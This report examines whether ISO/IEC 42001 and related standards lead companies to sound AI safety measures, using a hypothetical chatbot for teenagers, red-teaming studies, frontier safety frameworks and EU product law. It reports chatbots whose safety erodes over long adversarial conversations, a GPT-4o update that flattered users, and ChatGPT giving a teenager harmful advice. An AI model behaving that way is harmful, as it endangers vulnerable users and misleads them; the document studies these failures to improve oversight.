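A chatbot that fails on 1 message in 100 has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 50 messages without a failure. The team would need to test about 300 messages to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. At the same failure rate, a teenager who receives 40 replies in a long conversation has a 33 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

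Real conversations are probably worse than this, because the failure rate often rises as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested open-source models under persistent pressure from a user. The models gave safe responses 85 to 100 per cent of the time at the first turn, but as little as 15 per cent at the latest turn tested. A teenager in distress is not usually trying to break the chatbot's rules, so these figures do not apply directly to the example. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) used simulated children instead, and found that answers often got worse as the conversation went on, even where single answers scored well. Telling the model the child's age improved its answers overall but did not significantly slow the decline.

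The rigorous team tests whole conversations, and Mock and colleagues' study is a good example to follow. Twelve clinicians helped design the study. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message, facts the teenager might reveal later and a description of a safe response. An AI model then played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued it in different ways, so that the teenager accepted help in one version and refused it in another. Another AI model scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots.

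Half of the conversations included a standing instruction that told the chatbot its user was aged 13 to 17 and asked it to put the teenager's safety first. This is one of the easiest controls a company could try. With it, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent, and all 18 chatbots improved. But when the teenager only hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52 per cent of the time with or without the instruction. The failure rate for responding to self-harm also stayed close to 75 per cent.

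A team that tried the same instruction and looked only at the overall rate would conclude that it had nearly halved the problem, even though the instruction might not have reduced the hazard in this example at all.

The percentages are less reliable than the comparison between the two conditions, which used the same scenarios and scoring. The researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, which raises the rates. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic, and consumer apps may have safeguards that the tested versions lacked.

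Annex B supports the rigorous team's approach by recommending that methods of assessment "reflect attributes and characteristics of operation and use as closely as possible". Fifty single messages do not resemble an hour's conversation. This recommendation is perhaps the most useful sentence in the standard for this hazard, but it too is only guidance, so the minimal team can use another method.

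Clause 8.3 is binding and requires the company to verify the effectiveness of its risk treatment. This requirement is weaker than it sounds because the standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which the company carries out planned activities and achieves planned results. If the planned result was a hotline number on the screen, the minimal team can verify effectiveness in an afternoon by checking that the number appears.

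### After release

The minimal team monitors how often the hotline number appears and how users rate their conversations. User ratings are a poor guide here because they could go up while the chatbot became more dangerous. *AI and Suicide Prevention* warns that training on human feedback favours agreeable responses, which can harm someone who is thinking about suicide.

The rigorous team has clinicians read a sample of real conversations, with safeguards for privacy. It also uses an AI model to scan many more, and checks the model's judgements against the clinicians'. Mock and colleagues' results suggest that this check is worth doing. Their AI judge matched the clinicians' majority view on 91 per cent of items, but most of those items only concerned whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On the quality of the replies, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what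 chance would produce, and that figure is based on 58 items.

Clause 9.1 requires methods that ensure "valid results", as applicable. An auditor could argue that counting hotline messages is not a valid way to measure whether teenagers in crisis get safe replies. The minimal team could answer that the same clause lets the company decide what it needs to monitor, and that it never set out to measure the safety of those replies.

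Then a parent complains about a conversation. The standard's control on external reporting requires a way for people to report harm to the company, so both teams receive the complaint. The team doing the minimum apologises, adds a phrase to the filter and closes the case.

The rigorous team looks for the cause by reading the reasoning that the chatbot, like many others, writes out before it replies. The team finds that the chatbot noticed the warning sign but didn't raise it because the teenager had already refused help. Mock and colleagues found the same pattern in the reasoning they examined. When a chatbot noticed a risk but did not plan everything the situation called for, its reply failed 58 per cent of the time, not much better than the 66 per cent when it missed the risk altogether. When it noticed the risk and planned all the required steps, 14 per cent of replies failed. Easier cases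 may explain part of the difference, since a chatbot is more likely to notice an obvious risk. Still, the result gives the team reason to try telling the chatbot what to do after a refusal as well as what signs to look for.

Clause 10.2 has some of the strongest wording in the standard. After a nonconformity, the company must evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause, which includes determining the cause and whether similar problems exist or could occur. An auditor could fail the minimal team for only closing the case. But a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, so whether the clause applies to one terrible conversation depends on the requirement the company has set. A single reply that encourages self-harm breaches a requirement that the chatbot never do so, but may not breach a requirement that 95 per cent of replies are safe.

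At the annual management review, the minimal team's directors see a slide reporting that complaints are down and the internal audit found no problems. The rigorous team's directors hear from a clinician, read a few transcripts with the names removed, and decide whether teenagers should keep access while the engineers work on a fix. Both meetings cover everything Clause 9.3 requires the review to consider, including trends in monitoring results and changes in what interested parties need. The standard then requires decisions about improving the management system, but it does not oblige the directors to suspend the product, however bad the transcripts are.

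A new version of the model can undo this work. In 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter its users. Clause 8.2 requires another risk assessment "when significant changes are proposed or occur". That requirement is clear enough for an auditor to enforce, but the company can still repeat whichever tests it used the first time.

### Comparison with expert recommendations

The American Psychological Association's advisory contains recommendations for developers and policymakers, while Mock and colleagues mostly recommend ways of testing. The two sources are not fully independent, because Caroline Figueroa sat on the association's expert panel and is a corresponding author of the study. But both are independent of ISO/IEC 42001, so they provide an outside list for checking the rigorous team's work.

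In the table, a measure counts as reached by the process if some wording in the standard would lead a competent team to it. It counts as reached only with prior knowledge if the standard gives the team a chance to think of the measure but no reason to.

| Recommendation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tested route to human crisis support (American Psychological Association) | Reached by the process | Clause 8.3 requires the team to verify its treatment |
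| Psychologists involved throughout development (American Psychological Association) | Reached by the process | Clause 7.2 requires competence; Annex B mentions domain experts |
| Tests that follow whole conversations (Mock and colleagues) | Reached by the process | Annex B recommends tests close to real use |
| People reading a sample of real conversations (American Psychological Association) | Reached by the process | Clause 9.1 requires valid monitoring methods |
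| Tests in which the teenager refuses help or keeps pushing (Mock and colleagues) | Reached only if the team already knew to look | No wording points to this behaviour |
| Limits on flattery, memory and human-like manner (American Psychological Association) | Reached only if the team already knew to look | The team must already suspect that attachment to the chatbot can cause harm |
| Independent testing before release (American Psychological Association) | Not reached | The company may do all the testing itself |
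| Access to data for outside researchers (American Psychological Association) | Not reached | The company decides what to disclose |

The rigorous team does fairly well, but the minimal team could satisfy the same clauses without adopting any of the first four measures in the form the experts want. A team applying the standard arrives at those measures only if it is already looking for them.

The two measures that depend on prior knowledge are easy to overlook. A team could follow whole conversations and still simulate only cooperative teenagers. Mock and colleagues found that, without the instruction about age, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when the teenager turned down outside help. The rise appeared in 17 of the 18 chatbots. Clinicians who treat adolescents would probably expect some to refuse help, so a team that hired them might be more likely to test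 for this than one that relied on engineers and a general psychologist.

Limits on memory are harder still. Users like a chatbot that remembers them, and a team focused on unsafe replies has no obvious reason to see this as a danger. The association argues that memory can create the illusion of a continuous relationship, on which a lonely teenager may come to depend. If the team did not think of dependence during the impact assessment, no later clause would prompt the team to consider it.

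Independent testing and access for researchers are missing for a different reason. Both let outsiders check the company's work, while a management system mostly helps the company check itself. The association directs its call for independent testing partly at policymakers, asking them to require it for any AI system that children and adolescents can use. A company could commission such tests voluntarily and record them as an extra control, but it could follow the standard rigorously without them.

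Experts have also left some questions open. A clinician must sometimes break confidentiality to protect a patient in imminent danger, and *AI and Suicide Prevention* asks whether an AI system should do the same. It also asks whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should have the same protections. ISO/IEC 42001 makes the rigorous team consider the people on both sides of these decisions, but there is no agreed answer for the team to reach.

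### Published exercises on real systems

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tried something similar with real models. They wrote a profile, a set of practices for developers of general-purpose AI, that builds on NIST's voluntary AI framework and on ISO/IEC 23894. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) describes how they applied the profile retrospectively to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. For each model, they rated how far the developer had fulfilled each piece of guidance as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little information.

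The exercise produced ratings with reasons, which the team offers as an illustration of what its guidance means for real systems, not as evidence that the guidance makes models safer. The researchers worked as outsiders after the models were finished, whereas a developer would apply the guidance during development. They used only public information, so the ratings depend partly on how much a company publishes. A developer that tested carefully but kept the results private could be rated unclear. The researchers do not consider the guidance sufficient alone, and want governments to make standards mandatory and give regulators the power to enforce them.

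Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) updated the guidance in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* and published a second retrospective test on newer models alongside it. The profile is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. Its minimum steps include using red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and setting thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks. Under the profile, developers should also take these steps into account when deciding whether to go ahead with a model. A company that followed these steps would find it harder to release the chatbot based on 50 single messages.

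The company would still not learn from the profile what a teenager in crisis is likely to write. The researchers acknowledge that it lacks some guidance needed for particular applications, which they consider perhaps its most important limitation. Its readers would still need clinicians, as the rigorous team does.

*How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), by the audit firm Schellman, describes how StackAware, a small company that uses OpenAI's models in its work, assessed and treated its risks before obtaining a certificate. StackAware was too small to negotiate a separate system, so it accepted the risk that OpenAI might leak its data to other customers. It transferred some of the copyright risk by relying on OpenAI's promise to cover certain legal costs. To reduce the chance that its data would reappear in other people's conversations, it told staff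 to opt out of AI companies training on their inputs wherever they could.

These are sensible choices for a customer of OpenAI, and the process clearly made the company think about its position. StackAware also applied all 38 controls in Annex A, but none of the treatments Schellman describes is a test of the models' outputs. A buyer who knew only that a company had applied every control could not tell whether it had done the kind of testing that a chatbot for teenagers needs.

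### The limits of an exercise on paper

An example like this chatbot can show what the standard's wording allows. If even one file as thin as the minimal team's would satisfy clause 6.1.1 or 9.3, then those clauses do not guarantee a safe product. It is less certain that a real auditor would accept the file, because an experienced one might press the team on "realistic likelihood" or "valid results" until it did more.

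The example is much weaker evidence that rigorous teams reach the right measures. Anyone writing the rigorous version today can first read the psychologists' advice and the test results, and will tend to find wording in the standard that leads to them. The sentence in Annex B about realistic tests is easy to read as a reference to long conversations now that several studies have shown that safety declines over them. A team reading it in December 2023, when ISO/IEC published the standard, might have thought only of using realistic questions.

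The example also told both teams the hazard at the start. A real company would have to pick it out from hundreds of others, including fraud, bad medical advice, help with weapons and leaks of private data, and then decide to spend money on it before anyone had been hurt. A fairer test would give a team the chatbot and the standard without naming a hazard, and see whether the team listed teenagers in crisis.

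## Expert comparisons: general standards beside frontier AI safety practice

Many developers of the most capable general-purpose models have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Comparing these frameworks with general standards partly tests the claim that a rigorous process leads to the measures experts would recommend. The test is only partial because a company's safety researchers may have wanted more than it agreed to publish.

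### Where the frameworks go further

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. They also used ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards generally, and ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices. They chose the five frameworks because they were among the most established, not because they were the best.

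The comparison leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard governs how an organisation runs its processes overall, and risk management is only one component. The comparison's findings therefore apply to ISO/IEC 42001 indirectly, through the two risk standards that a company is most likely to use with it.

The frameworks are much more specific about AI. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold a model back. A threshold might be enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon. Some also say when to test more thoroughly. Microsoft, for example, investigates further if it finds early signs of a dangerous ability. Google tries to give a model tools during testing, so that the results reflect what people could build with it. Ziosi and colleagues found little like this in the general standards, which also rarely mention safeguards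 such as misuse filters or releasing a model in stages.

Some frameworks also give outsiders a larger role. OpenAI's provides for third parties to evaluate and stress-test its models, while the standards mostly cover consultation. Microsoft and Anthropic have procedures for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. Including ISO/IEC 42001, which the comparison omits, would narrow the gap, because one of its controls requires a way for people to report harm to the company. Most of the gap would remain, because the standard doesn't require outside testing or name any dangerous capability.

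Comparing documents cannot show whether a competent team applying ISO/IEC 23894 would have devised capability thresholds on its own. But the standard does not include them, and the companies that adopted them seem to have done so without using it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that the companies' frameworks generally neither build on the risk-management literature nor refer to it.

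### Where the standards ask for more

The comparison also offers some support to defenders of general standards. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation that sets risk criteria should consider how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, and how several risks might combine. The frontier AI frameworks tend to state their thresholds without justifying them. Anthropic, among the most explicit, explained that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether the tiers within a framework are comparable across types of risk, so a "high" rating for biology may not represent the same amount of risk as a "high" rating for hacking.

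The standards set out a procedure for finding risks, whereas most frameworks start from a fixed list. OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A teenager's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot could easily fall outside that definition. OpenAI may deal with such harms under other policies, but a company that relied only on its frontier framework could miss them. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 would at least give the company an occasion to consider them.

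Frontier AI frameworks are also weak on residual risk. Under Guide 51, an organisation evaluates risk before and after it applies safeguards, which separates the choice of safeguards from the decision to release. Microsoft does this and Meta also assesses residual risk, but the practice is less common in the other frameworks. The medical-device standard is also stricter about reusing evidence. A manufacturer that reuses a similar device's risk analysis must systematically work out how the differences between the devices could create hazards. Meta uses comparable models to decide which tests to run, but its framework doesn't make clear whether it does the same kind of check.

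Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge several times that companies may do more of this internally than they publish. Their comparison can therefore show what a framework commits a company to, but not what its staff do before a release.

### From a test score to a level of risk

The most serious gap is probably that test results are not linked to harm. A model's score on a set of hacking tasks is not enough to determine the level of risk, which also depends on who would use the model, how often, and what would stop them.

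Campos and colleagues propose a way to make the link. It starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the company must not exceed. Experts then work out step by step how the model could contribute to harm, and use this to set two thresholds, one for a measurable sign of danger, such as the score on the hacking tasks, and one for a measurable sign that the safeguards work. If the model reaches the first threshold, its safeguards must reach the second. If they can't, the company must pause development.

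The following figures are invented. Suppose N criminal attacks a year would use the model, each would succeed with probability q if nothing stopped it, and the safeguards block a share b of them. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

N × q × (1 − b)

Without safeguards, 20 attempted attacks a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would lead to an average of one successful attack a year. If the tolerance is one successful attack in ten years, the safeguards have to block 90 per cent of attacks. A new model with a higher test score might raise the chance of success to 10 per cent, and the company would then have to strengthen its safeguards to block 95 per cent.

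Each of these inputs is uncertain. The number of attacks is a guess, the chance of success would come from expert surveys, and the company would measure its safeguards against testers who may be less persistent than criminals. The tolerance, by contrast, is a choice. A company that set it at one attack a year could release the first model with no safeguards and still be following the same method. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratic process, and that companies should publish their own until regulators do.

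ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 call for a level of risk to compare with the criteria. This calculation supplies one, though neither standard contains it. A team that took the standards seriously would have to ask what its test scores meant. This gives some support to the view that rigorous application leads to good measures, though the team would have to work out the answer itself.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria derived from the scheme of Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost all scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have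 scored 54 per cent.

Several of these companies employ some of the field's most experienced researchers. If the scores are roughly right, expertise alone has not given them an orderly process, and a general standard could prompt them to do things they have neglected.

There are good reasons to discount the scores somewhat. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company with careful practices and vague wording would score badly. They checked whether each commitment was present but not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for a threshold that was too high to catch anything. Critics see the same weakness in ISO/IEC 42001. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework that came third, from the Abu Dhabi company G42. SaferAI staff also co-wrote *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent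 confirmation. The scores also predate the new version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026.

### What standards experts say about advanced AI

Documents contain little about how standards bodies work or who adopts their standards, so Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). People who write standards have an interest in promoting them, so the interviewees included people from competing institutions and people who use standards in government and business. One interviewee said that some standards writers treat ISO as the solution to every problem.

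The interviews centred on fairness in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Fairness is easier to measure in a narrow tool, such as software that screens job applicants, because an employer can compare the share of each group it selects. Under a US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the software selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

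A language model that writes stories or gives career advice has no selection rate. It can stereotype people without denying anyone a job, and companies that build products on it may pass that bias on to their customers. Agreeing on one measure internationally would also be difficult. One interviewee said deploying a system that followed the four-fifths rule would be illegal in the UK. ISO and IEC have published a technical specification with statistical measures of bias and methods for reducing it, but it doesn't focus on language models.

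The interviewees thought standards could help but described serious obstacles. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and the faster procedures allow less scrutiny and make it easier for companies to get their way. Standards bodies also expect people to settle disagreements on technical grounds, which works better for specifying shipping containers than for resolving disputes about justice. One interviewee contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards for large technology companies with civil-society experts who struggle to find five hours. Interviewees also said that several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent, so the people who know most about testing the newest models may have little say in the standards.

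Adoption was generally low, with ISO/IEC 42001 one of the exceptions. Some interviewees thought it might make more sense to certify organisations than language models, since a model changes so often that its certificate could soon be worthless. This is a reasonable argument for management-system standards, but a certificate that stays valid while the product changes also provides less evidence about the product.

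Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should concentrate on higher-level process and management standards for well-established problems, and that AI safety institutes and industry consortia, which can work faster, should write the detailed technical specifications. They considered letting newer organisations replace the traditional bodies altogether, as largely happened with internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards for their networks to connect, whereas safety standards mostly protect other people. Companies therefore have less reason to cooperate on safety standards without outside pressure, which governments and certification can help provide.

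This evidence is informed opinion. Roberts and Ziosi did not measure whether any standard had made a model fairer, and they do not present their case as representative. Fairness is more contested than many safety questions, such as whether a model can write working malware, so agreeing on values may be easier for those questions. Keeping standards up to date with the technology is probably difficult for both.

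### Pairing a general standard with detailed specifications

Under this division of labour, ISO/IEC 42001 would require a developer to test its model, and a separate specification would describe the test, which would serve a similar purpose to the helmet factory's drop test. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of MLCommons, an industry consortium whose safety benchmarks could specify the testing step of a general standard.

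A rigorous company can already do this, since ISO/IEC 42001 invites organisations to draw on other frameworks and standards. It is more plausible that competent people who follow the standard will reach the recommended measures if they also follow current specifications. But the specifications would then supply much of the safety content, and the standard would contribute by making the company look for them, pay for the tests and act on the results.

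Pairing the standard with a specification is less useful to a customer who wants to rely on a certificate. An auditor will struggle to fail a company for picking an easier test unless a law, a contract or the standard itself names the specification. A specification may also describe how to run a test without setting a passing score, leaving the company to decide what is good enough.

A general standard may be worth keeping even if good specifications exist. O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, recommended several layers of standards. One layer would require organisations to make extensive efforts to find and fix safety problems, and would forbid them to conclude that a system was safe just because it met a list of product requirements. For example, a chatbot could pass every published benchmark and still respond badly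 to teenagers in a crisis if none of the benchmarks covered that situation.

A commenter on the post, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, doubted that standards could do much to influence the leading companies and thought they mainly spread good practice from those companies to everyone else. If so, the pairing would help most at companies that build on or imitate frontier models, while the frontier developers would mostly supply the specifications.

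Formal standards bodies are starting to write the technical detail themselves. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced that an ANSI-accredited committee in the United States had started work on a framework for the risks unique to frontier AI. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, publicly backed the project. The forum had already argued in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that testing under frontier frameworks differs significantly from testing other AI, partly because it often involves far more sophisticated threat analysis.

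These projects are more technically detailed than Roberts and Ziosi would advise. A standard that named particular tests might be out of date by the time it was published, but one on how to run tests and report the results could last longer.

### Which open problems could a rigorous company solve?

The February 2026 review of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues helps distinguish gaps in current practice that a more careful company could close from those it could not. It sorts 39 problems in frontier AI risk management into three types. Eight reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, 19 a conflict with established risk management, and 12 poor implementation of what experts already agree on.

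These numbers don't measure how much of the field's difficulty each type accounts for. The review describes its list as illustrative and warns that an area may have few listed problems because researchers have not explored it enough. The list also leaves out monitoring, communication and record-keeping, which management-system standards cover extensively.

Unlearning, a technique for removing a dangerous ability from a trained model, is one area that lacks consensus. Current methods suppress the ability in most situations, but a determined user can restore it with the right prompts or some further training. A rigorous team could discover this by attacking its own model and then refuse to count unlearning as a reliable safeguard, but it could not make the removal permanent, because nobody yet knows how.

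Outside testing raises a similar problem. Testers who see only a model's outputs can miss risks, but deeper access could expose the company's secrets or make the model easier to steal. Experts have not agreed on how much access testers need or how to secure that access, so a company that gives outsiders generous access has no settled protocol to follow.

Applying the standard rigorously should help most where the problem is poor implementation. According to the review, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires a company to consider foreseeable misuse, so a company that followed it seriously would have to improve on this. The review also suggests that companies may have few rules for using new models internally, even though they often deploy their most advanced systems internally first. A company could write such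 rules under ISO/IEC 42001 if its management system covered its research laboratory.

By a rough sorting, a single company could do most of the work on about half of the 12 implementation problems. The rest require others to act. One is the independence of outside assessors, whom the developer often chooses and pays. Another is that companies apply different thresholds, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare their decisions, and no company can make its competitors use the same threshold.

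The conflicts with established risk management are harder to classify. In some cases, frontier developers have departed from a sound practice and could return to it. Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as an earlier model or a competitor's. If each model may be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth successor to the original can be about 2.6 times as risky, even if every release follows the rule. A rigorous company could avoid this by also setting an absolute limit. ISO/IEC 42001 would allow such a limit, but would also allow the company to rely on the moving baseline alone.

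In other cases, the established method itself fits poorly. In a hazard and operability study, chemical engineers take part of a process and ask what would happen if there were more of something than the design intended, or less, or none. This works when the design has a clear purpose and limits. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses that its developers never specified, so a team assessing it has no complete description of normal operation to vary. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this technique, so the team is free to adapt it or invent something better, but has no proven method to follow.

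Harm that builds up slowly is especially difficult to test for. The review describes a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times in many separate chats over several months. Developers usually evaluate their controls on short interactions, which would not reveal such a pattern, and even Mock and colleagues' tests each covered only a single conversation. A rigorous team could study volunteers for months, but the company might well replace the model before the study ended.

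## Regulatory practice: what product-safety law adds to a management system

A regulator can hold all AI companies to the same safety threshold, while a company can't impose its own on competitors. Regulators of dangerous products have long had to decide how far to trust a manufacturer's own process. Under European medical-device law, for example, manufacturers must have a management system, and the device itself must also meet certain requirements.

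### How Europe regulates medical devices

A company that makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, will usually run its design office and factory under ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for medical devices. Like ISO 9001, it covers matters such as who approves a design, how the company checks its suppliers and what it does with complaints. The company also applies the risk-management standard ISO 14971 to each model of pump. Under this standard, the company lists the ways the pump could hurt a patient, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, reduces the risks and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

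ISO 14971 requires criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't supply them, so on its own it would leave the manufacturer almost as free as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Regulation removes some of this freedom. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that a manufacturer must show that its safeguards match the state of the art and that the product's benefits outweigh any remaining risk. Manufacturers also choose safeguards in a set order, first making the design itself safe where they can, then adding guards, and then giving users warnings and instructions. In the chatbot example, the minimal team's statement in the terms of use that the chatbot was not a therapist would come last in this order.

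Standards for particular products add physical limits and tests. In January 2026, the European Commission updated the list of standards that support the medical-device law, including those for neurosurgical implants and for small-bore connectors, the fittings that join medical tubes (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193*). A June update, summarised by the certification company DQS, covered protection against injuries from needles and other sharps, as well as equipment such as washer-disinfectors.

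The connectors are an example of what a management system cannot do. A careful pump maker might realise that a nurse could attach a feeding tube to a drip by mistake. The maker cannot prevent this alone, because another company may have made the tube. A shared standard can prevent it by giving feeding tubes and drips different fittings that will not join.

The European Commission can also write technical requirements itself, which EU law calls common specifications. One specification covers diagnostic tests for conditions such as HIV and COVID-19. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, it sets out how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which measurements to record and what thresholds the test must exceed. A manufacturer therefore cannot pass by running too few trials, as the minimal team did when it sent its chatbot 50 messages.

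For most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body must also assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. Notified bodies are organisations that governments designate to assess products. They can fail, as one did when a French company hid its use of industrial silicone in breast implants, but they provide an outside check on the manufacturer's decisions that ISO/IEC 42001 does not require.

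### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use IEC 61508 to design electronic safety systems, such as one that opens a relief valve when the pressure in a chemical vessel gets too high. The standard links the size of a risk to the measures for controlling it. Engineers work out how reliable the system must be and assign it one of four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only when needed, level 1 allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

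Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the most that anyone will tolerate is one burst vessel in 5,000 years. The highest acceptable probability that the system fails when needed is the tolerable rate of accidents divided by the rate of demands:

(1/5,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.002

The system may fail once in 500 demands, which puts it at level 2. Tables in the standard list the design and testing techniques that suit that level.

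The tolerable rate of accidents still comes from outside the standard. If the company decided that one burst in 500 years was acceptable, the calculation would give 0.02 and the system would need only level 1. Lenient criteria can therefore weaken the result here, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001. But once the engineers have settled the level, they can't pick an easier set of tests.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach for cars, and IEC 62304 adapts it for medical software. Applying it to AI is much harder. Engineers can divide conventional software into small parts, check each one and then check that they work together. Pouget and Zuhdi compare a machine-learning system to a human body rather than an engine, because nobody designed its internal workings by hand and people must judge it mostly by testing its behaviour. The part of IEC 61508 on software recommends against using AI in safety-critical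 systems for this reason. ISO and IEC have since begun work on a technical specification for AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

One AI standard, IEEE 7001 from an international engineers' association, does have measurable levels. It defines five tiers of transparency for autonomous systems, and an assessor can check objectively which tier a system has reached. But Pouget and Zuhdi point out that the tiers are not tied to a risk assessment, so the standard gives little help in deciding which tier a particular product needs.

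### AI medical devices approved without AI standards

European practice also gives some support to the view that detailed AI standards are unnecessary. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 medical devices that used AI received CE marking, the sign that a product conforms to EU law, although no standard covered AI in medical devices. More than half were for radiology.

Pouget and Zuhdi attribute this mainly to the devices' narrow purposes. Developers had trained most of them in targeted ways on well-defined, closed datasets, and regulators understood the inputs, outputs and setting well enough to judge the devices. If a tool looks for fractures in wrist X-rays, for instance, an assessor can ask how it performed on X-rays that were not in its training data and compare its answers with radiologists'.

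This precedent is evidence that competent assessors can sometimes manage without a test written specifically for AI. The manufacturers still had to comply with medical-device law, so regulators were not relying on a management system alone. The precedent also does not show that the devices were safe, because CE marking only allows a company to sell a product, and a count of marked devices does not measure how patients fared. Outside assessors may not have examined all 240 devices, since manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices can apply the mark without a notified body.

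The precedent is weaker still for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use for an assessor to judge. Developers tend to look for problems that matter in most settings, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data. These checks can be worthwhile but may reveal little about whether the model gives good advice on chest pain.

The assessor also lacks the other advantages of assessing a narrow device. The training data are too large and varied to examine closely, and similar questions can get very different answers. Pouget and Zuhdi were writing about GPT-4, but newer models have an even wider range of uses, so this problem has probably grown.

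A company that builds a medical product on somebody else's model also has less control. IEC 62304 requires a manufacturer that includes off-the-shelf software to assess that software's safety from the supplier's documentation, and to add its own controls, risk analysis and tests if the documentation is inadequate. The same rule could work for a product built on a general-purpose model, although it is uncertain how far a company can correct a model's bias or unreliability by training it further.

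### The EU AI Act as product-safety law

The EU AI Act applies this tradition to AI. Kaminski (2026) describes the Act as built on Europe's product-safety regime, although its later provisions on general-purpose models depart from that structure. She calls it a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law around a softer body of technical standards. Almada and Petit (2025) see the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental-rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if the differences between the two traditions are ignored.

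The strictest product requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff or that runs critical infrastructure. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is broad. For example, people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and the data must have "appropriate statistical properties".

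Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company can use another method but then has to justify it.

The Act sometimes sets a limit directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under its recitals, the ban can cover a system made for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A manager's acceptance of the residual risk would not make such a system lawful.

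The chatbot for homework and conversation would probably not count as high-risk, so the EU's most detailed product requirements would not protect the teenager in that example, even though general-purpose chatbots are among the hardest products for a company to assess alone. The developer would have separate duties for the general-purpose model, and could follow a voluntary code of practice to help meet them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, so following the code would not provide one.

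Outside assessment is also less common for AI systems than for medical devices. Among systems that are high-risk because the Act lists their use, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. Hiring is a listed use, so a company that sells hiring software assesses its own product, though authorities can investigate it later.

### Why existing international standards were not enough

In May 2023 the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects to support the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why adopting international standards would not have been enough, though it could have saved time.

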